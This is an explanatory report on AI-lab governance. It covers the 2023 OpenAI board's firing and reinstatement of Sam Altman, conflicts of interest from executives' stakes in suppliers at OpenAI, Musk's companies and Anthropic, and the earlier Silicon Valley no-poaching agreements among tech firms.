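At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members.

| Director | Ties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Fired on November 17; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Lost board seat on November 17; returned only as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist; owned part of OpenAI | Voted to fire Altman; left the board that month |
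| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose app Poe offered several labs' chatbots | Voted to fire Altman; stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University; formerly at Open Philanthropy | Voted to fire Altman; left the board that month |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; director since 2018 | Voted to fire Altman; left the board that month |
| Reid Hoffman | Early OpenAI donor; Microsoft director; co-founder of Inflection AI | Left in March 2023 |
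| Shivon Zilis | Worked at three of Musk's companies; has children with him | Left in 2023, after Musk started xAI |
| Will Hurd | Former congressman | Left in 2023, while running for president |

Hoffman said that leaving would avoid conflicts between OpenAI and startups backed by his venture firm, Greylock. Zilis had a more personal conflict. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), she testified that she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022 that Musk was the father of her twins, after a news outlet warned her it was about to report it. The board discussed the matter and let her stay. She said she did not talk to Musk about OpenAI's business while she was a director, and she voted for the 2023 Microsoft investment that Musk later attacked in court. The judge in his lawsuit let jurors hear about the relationship because it was relevant to her credibility and her "role as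 a conduit between Musk and OpenAI" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). This ruling only concerned evidence and did not find that she had leaked anything as a director.

The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd made Altman's removal possible. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures cut the board from nine directors to six, which lowered a majority from five votes to four. Sutskever and the three outsiders could now outvote Altman and Brockman. On the old board they would have needed one more vote, which they might have got from Zilis, who considered Altman a friend but had her own doubts about his candor.

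### Why the directors fired Altman

OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that there was no single cause, only a pattern involving his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

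One example was the launch of ChatGPT. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of it from Twitter, GeekWire reported. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. In another example, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey.

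Much of the other evidence came from two executives who worked for Altman. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors because he feared Altman would find a way to make their discussions disappear.

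Relations within the board were also bad. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea.

Microsoft's executives suspected a quarrel between colleagues. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Scott had not attended the board's discussions, but Sutskever was in an awkward position because he supervised Altman as a director and worked for him as chief scientist. He therefore had better information than the outsiders and more personal reasons to want a change.

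### The five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had no other warning. Brockman resigned that evening, along with the head of research and several others.

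By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet received, according to GeekWire's account of the court exhibits. That weekend, OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic.

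On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she was now helping him return. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). On Sunday night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

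Employees then wrote to the board threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, and more than 750 people signed within days. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

On Tuesday Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text message. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

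### Pressure from friends and pressure from money

Altman's friends and contacts helped him a great deal that week. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, he thanked Hurd, Taylor, Summers and Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, for putting "their lives on hold" to help. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Even Shear, the board's choice of interim chief executive, had been in Y Combinator's first class with Altman. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, but someone with no tie to Altman might well have asked for the same thing when taking over a company in that state.

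Some investors applied public pressure. In a comment reported by Fortune (2023), Vinod Khosla, an early backer, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The comment may have damaged the directors' reputations, but it gave Khosla no power over their votes. The board could fire Altman without asking any investor (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

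Employees had money at stake as well as loyalties. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and according to Fortune (2023), the sale was almost certain to fall through unless Altman returned. The letter therefore can't show how many employees signed because they admired him, because they wanted to sell their shares, or because their colleagues had signed. Microsoft's offer also made quitting much less risky, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left.

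Toner gave the clearest evidence that Microsoft's offer mattered. She testified that it "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threats more credible, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Other accounts of the directors' attitude may seem to conflict with her testimony. Murati told Altman early on Monday that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

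The accounts are consistent if the directors cared where the employees went. If the staff had scattered, the nonprofit would have lost its lab, but it might have slowed a technology it considered dangerous. If they had all moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work without a nonprofit board above them.

Microsoft's interest was commercial. Nadella testified that he had worried about employees joining competitors. In texts about new directors, he objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety had been the problem.

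Nadella also testified that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor said the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". But Altman asked the executives whether they could "live with" the new board before accepting it, so he evidently thought he needed their support. The new board also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which later became an antitrust issue.

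### The proposed merger with Anthropic

Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors had met with Anthropic about a plan for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. In his deposition, he said the talks took place that Saturday or Sunday and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he said the other directors were much more supportive and remembered Toner as the most supportive.

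Toner publicly disputed this account. Marketing AI Institute reported that Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. In his deposition, however, he said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Reports of the trial do not settle the question.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer traced ties from Toner to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties could explain why a call was easy to arrange at short notice, but they are weak evidence that Toner wanted to help Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. The board had just lost its chief executive and needed someone who could run a leading AI lab. Anthropic's founders had done so and already knew OpenAI.

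Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. One may have been Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, whose 2019 deal gave it approval rights over major decisions, including mergers. If those terms still applied, the board could fire Altman on its own but would have needed Microsoft's approval to merge the company.

### The WilmerHale review

The agreement that brought Altman back included an independent review of what had happened. Taylor and Summers made up the committee in charge and hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

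In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

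That last finding is narrow, because a board can replace a chief executive without showing that it had no choice. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The summary also does not say whether Altman had misled the directors. It attributes the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The directors' testimony is compatible with this, because they complained mainly about what Altman told them, but some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews.

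OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't see which accusations WilmerHale checked, what Altman said in reply or where witnesses disagreed. This matters more than usual because the lawyers examining Altman's conduct were chosen by a committee whose two members he had proposed as directors and publicly thanked for their help during the crisis.

There are also reasons to trust the review. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was on the board that received it. Altman had accepted Summers reluctantly, and Smith had warned him that Summers would decide his future. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the review to judge its integrity. A summary written purely to protect Altman would probably not have endorsed the old board's statement.

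In February 2026 Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review from the jury. His lawyers argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to question the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). The judge largely agreed the following month. She allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but defense witnesses could not say that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. She thought such testimony would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

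The judge did not find that the review was biased. Her order also disadvantaged Altman, because jurors heard former directors and executives describe him as dishonest but did not hear WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct did not require his removal. The jurors decided the case on timing, so they did not have to choose between the accounts.

### The board since 2023

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who then ran Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The board later added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie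 Mellon University.

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He said he was stepping back from public commitments, a reason unrelated to OpenAI's business or to Altman.

By May 2026 Simo had also left the board, and its other members were Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had fired Altman. Most of the current directors joined after seeing what happened to the last board that tried to remove him. That could make them more cautious about confronting him, or better prepared if they have to.

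### Too few allies, or a badly run dismissal?

The dispute may show that directors with few ties to management can fire a chief executive but can't make the decision last. The outsiders had no shares to lose, and they acted once Altman's friends no longer made up a majority. But their distance from the company left them with little support inside it. Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. Employees who barely knew the directors had little reason to believe them over Altman.

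Alternatively, the directors may have failed because they handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation. The directors also relied on Murati to lead the company without making sure she would defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive", waiting to see which side would prevail without realizing that her own support could decide the outcome.

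The two explanations overlap, because Altman's ties were one reason for the poor process. The directors kept their plans secret from almost everyone, and how quickly his supporters organized suggests the directors were right to expect resistance. But secrecy explains only why they did not warn Altman or Microsoft. They could still have checked Sutskever's evidence, settled Murati's role and prepared a detailed explanation to publish at noon on Friday.

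Better preparation by the board might have divided the employees, especially if Murati had told them that her complaints had contributed to the decision. But it would not have changed the pending share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire everyone. The board probably lost support so quickly because its process was poor, and it could not wait for employees to calm down because Microsoft had offered to hire them. A single case can't show whether a well-prepared board would have won.

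The directors still won some concessions. Altman had to accept an outside review and spent more than three months off the board, and Brockman had not returned to it by May 2026. Altman told Microsoft's executives that the terms were "bullshit", but said he would accept them to save the company.

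## What happens when a lab's leader also owns part of its suppliers?

The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 had also worried about how little they knew about his personal investments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). Financial disclosures in Elon Musk's lawsuit later showed that Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, GeekWire reported. He owns almost none of OpenAI, so he can profit from a purchase that is a bad deal for the lab. Musk's companies also buy from one another, and Anthropic buys most of its computing power from its own investors.

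### What the disclosure rule covers

Related-party transactions are legal and sometimes sensible, since an insider may offer help that a stranger would not. The danger is that one person can influence the buyer while profiting through the seller.

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires listed companies to disclose deals above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, describe the interest and give the amount. It must also explain how it reviews such deals and identify any it did not review. A company listing for the first time must disclose such deals from roughly the previous three years.

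Item 404 has a large exception. An executive who owns less than 10% of a supplier, or sits on its board, does not have a material interest for those reasons alone. The rule also requires only disclosure, so a company can make a terrible deal and still comply by publishing the details.

Companies use three main safeguards against bad deals: the insider recuses themselves, directors with no stake approve the terms, and somebody checks that the price is what unrelated parties would have agreed to (an arm's-length price). Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party deals, even at a controlled company. Stock market rules like this don't bind private companies, though their directors still owe them a fiduciary duty.

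### How a leader with no shares in the lab can gain

Suppose a lab pays $1.2 billion for equipment worth $1 billion, and its chief executive owns 30% of the supplier. Ignoring taxes, the supplier's owners gain an extra $200 million, of which $60 million goes to the chief executive. The chief executive's loss from the overpayment depends on how much of the lab they own.

| Chief executive's share of the lab | Gain through the supplier | Loss through the lab | Net result |
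|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 million | $0 | $60 million gain |
| 5% | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million gain |
| 30% | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| 40% | $60 million | $80 million | $20 million loss |

A chief executive who owns a share s of a supplier and a share l of the lab has a net gain of (s − l) × the amount the lab overpays that supplier. Giving the chief executive shares in the lab reduces the incentive to overpay, but removes it only when l is at least as large as s.

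The chief executive can gain even if the lab pays a fair price, because a contract with a famous lab can make the supplier more valuable. If investors value the supplier at $5 billion before the contract and $8 billion after it, the chief executive's 30% stake is worth $900 million more, and the lab may not have paid anything yet.

This arithmetic shows a motive that the chief executive may never act on. Someone without shares in the lab can still care a great deal about its success because of their reputation or belief in its mission.

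### Altman's investments and OpenAI

Altman's salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he told Vanity Fair his only financial interest in OpenAI was a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He now thinks not taking shares was a mistake, because people distrusted his reasons.

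On June 24, 2026, the Wall Street Journal and The Information published new details of Altman's investments and OpenAI's finances. According to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, the Journal identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio, at least ten of which had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. The Wallstreetcn article is hostile to Altman and calls OpenAI his private cash machine, so its figures deserve more weight than its conclusions.

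| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, worth $1.65 billion in late 2025 | Rights to buy electricity; a rejected investment of about $500 million |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Early investor | A major chip purchase |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging research) | $258 million in December 2025 | A research partnership |
| Reddit (social media) | A significant personal stake | A $200 million data deal |
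| Stoke Space (rockets) | Held through his family office | Talks about data centers in space |

Helion is the best documented case because Altman had to answer questions about it under oath. He became its chair in 2015, invested $375 million in it in 2021 and left its board in March 2026. According to reporting cited by the House committee, he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees stayed out of an online discussion of the idea because they worried their comments might end up in court.

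OpenAI refused to invest. It got rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a newsletter summary of the Journal's reporting. Fifty gigawatts is about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and no company has yet shown that fusion is commercially viable. Wallstreetcn reported that Shivon Zilis, the former OpenAI director who worked for Musk, testified that fusion was speculative and the agreement baffled her.

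Helion used its agreement with OpenAI to attract other investors. In June 2026 Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's main backers, invested at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which made Altman's stake worth at least $4.1 billion. When Altman testified in May, OpenAI had still not bought any electricity from Helion. The agreement can't account for the whole increase in Helion's valuation, since Helion also has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028. But the June price suggests that OpenAI was right not to invest $500 million at a valuation of $35 billion, since the shares it would have bought were worth only about $220 million at Thrive's valuation.

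Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details, which fits his account. Helion's spokesperson also said that Altman had recused himself and that he left Helion's board so the companies could explore partnerships.

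However, this kind of recusal starts too late to stop the chief executive from suggesting a deal or influencing earlier choices about which kinds of energy OpenAI should pursue. Altman said "a huge percentage" of his time went into securing energy and computing power, work he used to do while chairing Helion's board. Employees comparing energy suppliers were unlikely to forget that their boss owned a third of one of them.

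It is also unclear who made the decisions in Altman's place. OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, but OpenAI did not disclose the details, according to the reporting in the House letter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a possible substitute, owns part of Altman's family fund and of two startups Altman backed. He also has a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at its March valuation of $852 billion. By the formula above, he would lose money if OpenAI overpaid a supplier, unless he owned more than 3.5% of that supplier.

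The Cerebras purchase may have been good for both Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI wanted an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and its order helped Cerebras go public in May 2026. Altman had been an investor in Cerebras for nearly a decade, and the value of his stake rose more than sixfold in about six months. The Information also named OpenAI among the winners from the listing. Whether OpenAI got a fair price depends on what competing chips would have cost, and those figures are not public.

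Retro could gain from its partnership without selling OpenAI anything, because working with a leading lab may impress investors. OpenAI said in January 2025 that Altman had not been directly involved in the work.

Altman took part in the negotiations with Reddit despite owning a stake in it. According to GeekWire, he testified that the data deal grew out of mediation over a threatened lawsuit, and that the directors wanted him involved because he knew the background best. That is a reasonable argument for having him brief the negotiators but a weaker one for letting him negotiate, since he could have explained the background and then left.

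### Inquiries into OpenAI's conflicts

The House Oversight Committee confirmed in its letter of May 8, 2026 that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest when nonprofits' money goes into startups. It asked OpenAI for a briefing and for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The letter relies largely on press reports and makes no finding that Altman did anything wrong.

It is less clear whether the SEC is investigating. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to look into the matter before OpenAI goes public, according to the Journal. The summary of Wallstreetcn's article refers to an SEC investigation, but the article itself describes only this request. The SEC has not publicly confirmed an investigation, though it usually keeps its investigations private.

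*OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public. The Information obtained figures from the filing showing that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, as did 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its models. These percentages are a poor measure of Altman's own investments, because much of the money went to companies such as Microsoft that are both shareholders and suppliers. OpenAI also received $758 million in revenue from related parties, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and paid for some computing with $488 million of its own shares.

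### Dealings among Musk's companies

Unlike Altman, Musk owns large stakes in both the buyer and the seller in many of his companies' deals. He gains from an overpayment only if he owns a larger share of the seller than of the buyer, but an investor who owns only the buyer loses whether or not Musk gains.

SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million in goods and services from Tesla in 2025, as Sriram reported for Reuters from SpaceX's prospectus. Batteries for xAI accounted for $506 million of that. SpaceX's own purchases rose from $4 million in 2024 to $144 million in 2025, according to Electrek (2026). They included $131 million of Cybertrucks at suggested retail prices, enough for more than 1,000 trucks. The retail price is easy to check and ensures that SpaceX did not pay more than other customers, though a company buying that many trucks might expect a discount. A fair price also does not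 prove that SpaceX needed the trucks.

Other deals link SpaceX to Musk's private businesses. His tunneling firm, The Boring Company, does construction work for SpaceX, and xAI makes lease payments to Musk Industries, which he owns. Tesla invested $2 billion in SpaceX in 2026. The two companies are also planning joint projects, including a chip-manufacturing venture called Terafab, but have not agreed on financial terms or on who will own the technology. Musk runs both companies, and any split they choose will favor one company's shareholders over the other's.

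SpaceX acknowledged that there may be "conflicts of interest" but said its ties to Musk's other companies benefit investors, according to *SpaceX Filing Reveals How Elon Musk's Companies Pay Each Other* (2026). This could be true if, for example, Tesla delivers batteries sooner than an unrelated supplier would. But SpaceX's charter lets Musk and some other directors pursue certain business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to SpaceX first.

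The largest of these deals involves Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director and close friend of Musk. A Delaware judge found that Gracias was not independent when he served on Tesla's board. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that an xAI subsidiary signed three equipment leases with Gracias's firm, Valor Equity Partners, between October 2025 and April 2026. The leases commit the subsidiary to paying a total of about $20 billion for AI chips. It paid $885 million in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026.

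The leases work much like loans. The subsidiary sold chips to Valor and rented them back but kept effective control, so SpaceX had to record about $9 billion as debt. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so the investors who bought shares in its listing now share the risk. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports that they bought $85.7 billion of shares.

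Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, noticed that SpaceX told investors its terms with Tesla were no less favorable than a stranger would offer, but did not say the same about its terms with Valor. He said the payments could be a "disguised dividend" to Gracias if the price was too high. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, called the arrangement the worst of its kind she had seen. Valor and SpaceX did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

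The missing assurance is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that SpaceX overpaid. US accounting rules let a company claim that a deal with a related party was at arm's length only if it can prove it, and comparable deals of this size may be hard to find. One test would be to compare the interest rate implied by the leases with the 12.5% that xAI was paying on some of its secured debt. A much higher rate would support Willens's suspicion, while a similar or lower one would suggest that Valor gave xAI reasonable terms.

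SpaceX also did not disclose whether Gracias recused himself when the board approved the leases. The first two leases date from before February 2026, when xAI was still a separate company, so SpaceX's board may not have voted on them. SpaceX took on the obligations when it bought xAI, and Gracias had an interest in that decision too. He owns part of SpaceX, which gives him some reason to protect it. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts his economic stake at 4%. Roytburg gives 7.3%, possibly because that figure covers only one class of shares.

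### Anthropic's investors as suppliers

At Anthropic, the main overlap is between investors and suppliers. The company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The minimum for Google was $114.5 billion in the original IPO filing a week earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

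The formula also applies to a supplier that owns part of its customer. Google keeps all the revenue from its cloud business and owns about 14% of Anthropic. If Anthropic overpaid Google by a dollar, Google would lose about 14 cents through its stake, for a net gain of about 86 cents. But Google's shares carry almost no votes, so it can't use them to make Anthropic accept a high price. Anthropic can also make its three cloud suppliers compete for its business, at least until it has signed the contracts.

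Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Paying in notes lets Anthropic keep more cash while it is growing fast, but it raises the total cost of the chips and could make it harder to change suppliers.

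These relationships are mostly absent from the related-party section of Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic defines related persons by their voting shares, while its investor-suppliers hold non-voting shares. Amazon falls outside the definition even though it valued its investment at $238.7 billion on September 30. The definition follows the 5% test in Item 404, which also counts only voting shares. Anthropic describes the supply contracts elsewhere in the prospectus, so it has not concealed them, but someone who read only the related-party section would miss the company's most important business ties.

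Family relationships are easier to identify under SEC rules, which require companies to disclose those among directors and executive officers. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Item 404 also covers a relative's job if it pays more than $120,000, so it would normally apply to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. Published accounts of Anthropic's filing describe no executive's stake in a supplier comparable to Altman's in Helion.

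### Which safeguards would catch the problem?

Recusal would work better if it began before anyone proposed a deal. The chief executive could give the board a full list of their investments, and someone else could decide whether OpenAI should approach any of those companies. That person would need to report to the board on these matters. Otherwise, the chief executive could still affect that person's pay and career.

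The value of independent approval depends on what the directors know. They need to see competing offers, hire their own experts and find out who first suggested the deal. They can check the price of chips or batteries fairly easily because other companies sell them, but it is much harder to check the price of electricity from a fusion plant that does not exist yet. Directors could instead ask a proposed supplier for shares, or the right to buy them cheaply, so that the lab benefits too if its contract makes the supplier more valuable.

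Paying Altman in OpenAI shares would not by itself remove his conflict of interest. Because he owns about a third of Helion, he would need about a third of OpenAI, or $284 billion of shares at the March valuation, to have no incentive to let OpenAI overpay Helion. Selling his Helion stake would remove the conflict and cost OpenAI much less. But requiring every chief executive to sell such stakes could discourage people from investing in technologies that AI labs may later need.

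OpenAI does not have to comply with Item 404 while it is private, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. Outsiders know the size of his Helion stake largely because Musk sued, and know about the proposed $500 million investment because the Journal reported it. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its prospectus should cover deals back to 2024, the year of its first agreement with Helion. A later listing could leave out some early deals. OpenAI must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

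Even then, the disclosures will have gaps. They may omit a stake of less than 10% in a supplier, and they will not include a proposal that OpenAI has already rejected. Companies can also black out contract terms they consider confidential and not material. Anthropic withheld the price of its chips and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, when it priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and must now update its related-party disclosures every year. Its business partners may still reveal little about their side of the deals. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but called it only "Customer B" in a later quarterly report.

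## Do close ties help rivals collude, or help them cooperate on safety?

An understanding between the heads of two rival companies may leave only a few emails, whereas a company's purchase from its own chief executive usually leaves a contract and an invoice. The understanding may be collusion, in which competitors agree to compete less at the expense of their customers or workers. Rivals could also agree to something that might benefit everyone, such as slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, which the heads of several labs publicly supported in September 2026. The same antitrust statute covers both kinds of agreement, and both depend on each leader expecting the others to keep their word.

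### Silicon Valley's agreements not to recruit

The best-documented collusion among technology leaders who knew each other was over hiring. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010), the government sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar on September 24, 2010, over a series of two-company deals not to "cold call" each other's staff, that is, not to approach employees who had not applied for a job. The deals covered "highly skilled technical employees", according to the Federal Register (2010). Because California courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements, a company there could not stop an engineer from joining a rival, but it could ask the rival not to cold call its engineers.

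Employees could still apply for jobs themselves, but many people learn what they could earn elsewhere only when another company approaches them. The Justice Department said the agreements had probably deprived workers of that information and of better jobs.

Apple had deals with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google also had deals with Intel and Intuit, according to Channel Insider's *Google, Apple, Intel, Others Settle with Justice on Employment Issue* (2010). The government alleged that senior officials at all six companies had sought and enforced the deals, according to Davis Polk's *Antitrust Division Sues Six Firms for Entering into Illegal Agreements* (2010). Emails from a later employee lawsuit show how the officials did this.

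In February 2005, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, phoned Google co-founder Sergey Brin to complain that Google was recruiting Apple's browser engineers. Brin told colleagues that Jobs had said hiring any of them "means war". Bill Campbell, an Apple director who also advised Google's leaders, soon told Jobs that Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had stopped the recruiting. Two years later, a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer, and Jobs complained to Schmidt. Jobs replied with a smiley face when he learned that Google had fired the recruiter.

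Four of the five pairs of companies had a person in common.

| Agreement | Personal link between the companies |
|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Arthur Levinson was a director of both; Schmidt joined Apple's board in 2006; Campbell was an Apple director and Google adviser |
| Apple and Pixar | Jobs had run both, and joined Disney's board when it bought Pixar |
| Google and Intel | Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, was a Google director |
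| Google and Intuit | Campbell chaired Intuit and advised Google |
| Apple and Adobe | No shared director; Jobs and Adobe's chief executive agreed by email |

Otellini described his arrangement with Schmidt as a handshake and wrote, "I would not like this broadly known." Schmidt once asked a colleague to pass on details of Google's hiring restrictions verbally because he did not want a paper trail.

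Shared directors don't fully explain the no-recruiting agreements. Google stopped recruiting from Apple more than a year before Schmidt joined Apple's board, and Adobe shared no director with Apple. The ties probably did more to keep the agreements going than to start them. When a recruiter broke an agreement, the affected chief executive could contact someone who already took his calls and could fix the problem the same day.

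Jobs also relied on threats. In 2007 he proposed a similar arrangement to Ed Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, and raised the possibility of patent lawsuits. Colligan refused and told him the plan was "likely illegal". Sheryl Sandberg said in a sworn statement that she also refused when Google executives raised Facebook's hiring of Google staff in 2008. She had left Google for Facebook only months earlier, so a recent and close tie did not produce an agreement in that case.

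The companies settled the government's case without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. They promised not to make no-poaching agreements for five years (Boulton, 2010, *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*). Google said there was no evidence that its policy had held down hiring or wages. Schmidt and Levinson had each given up one of their two board seats in 2009, during a federal Section 8 inquiry into the overlap.

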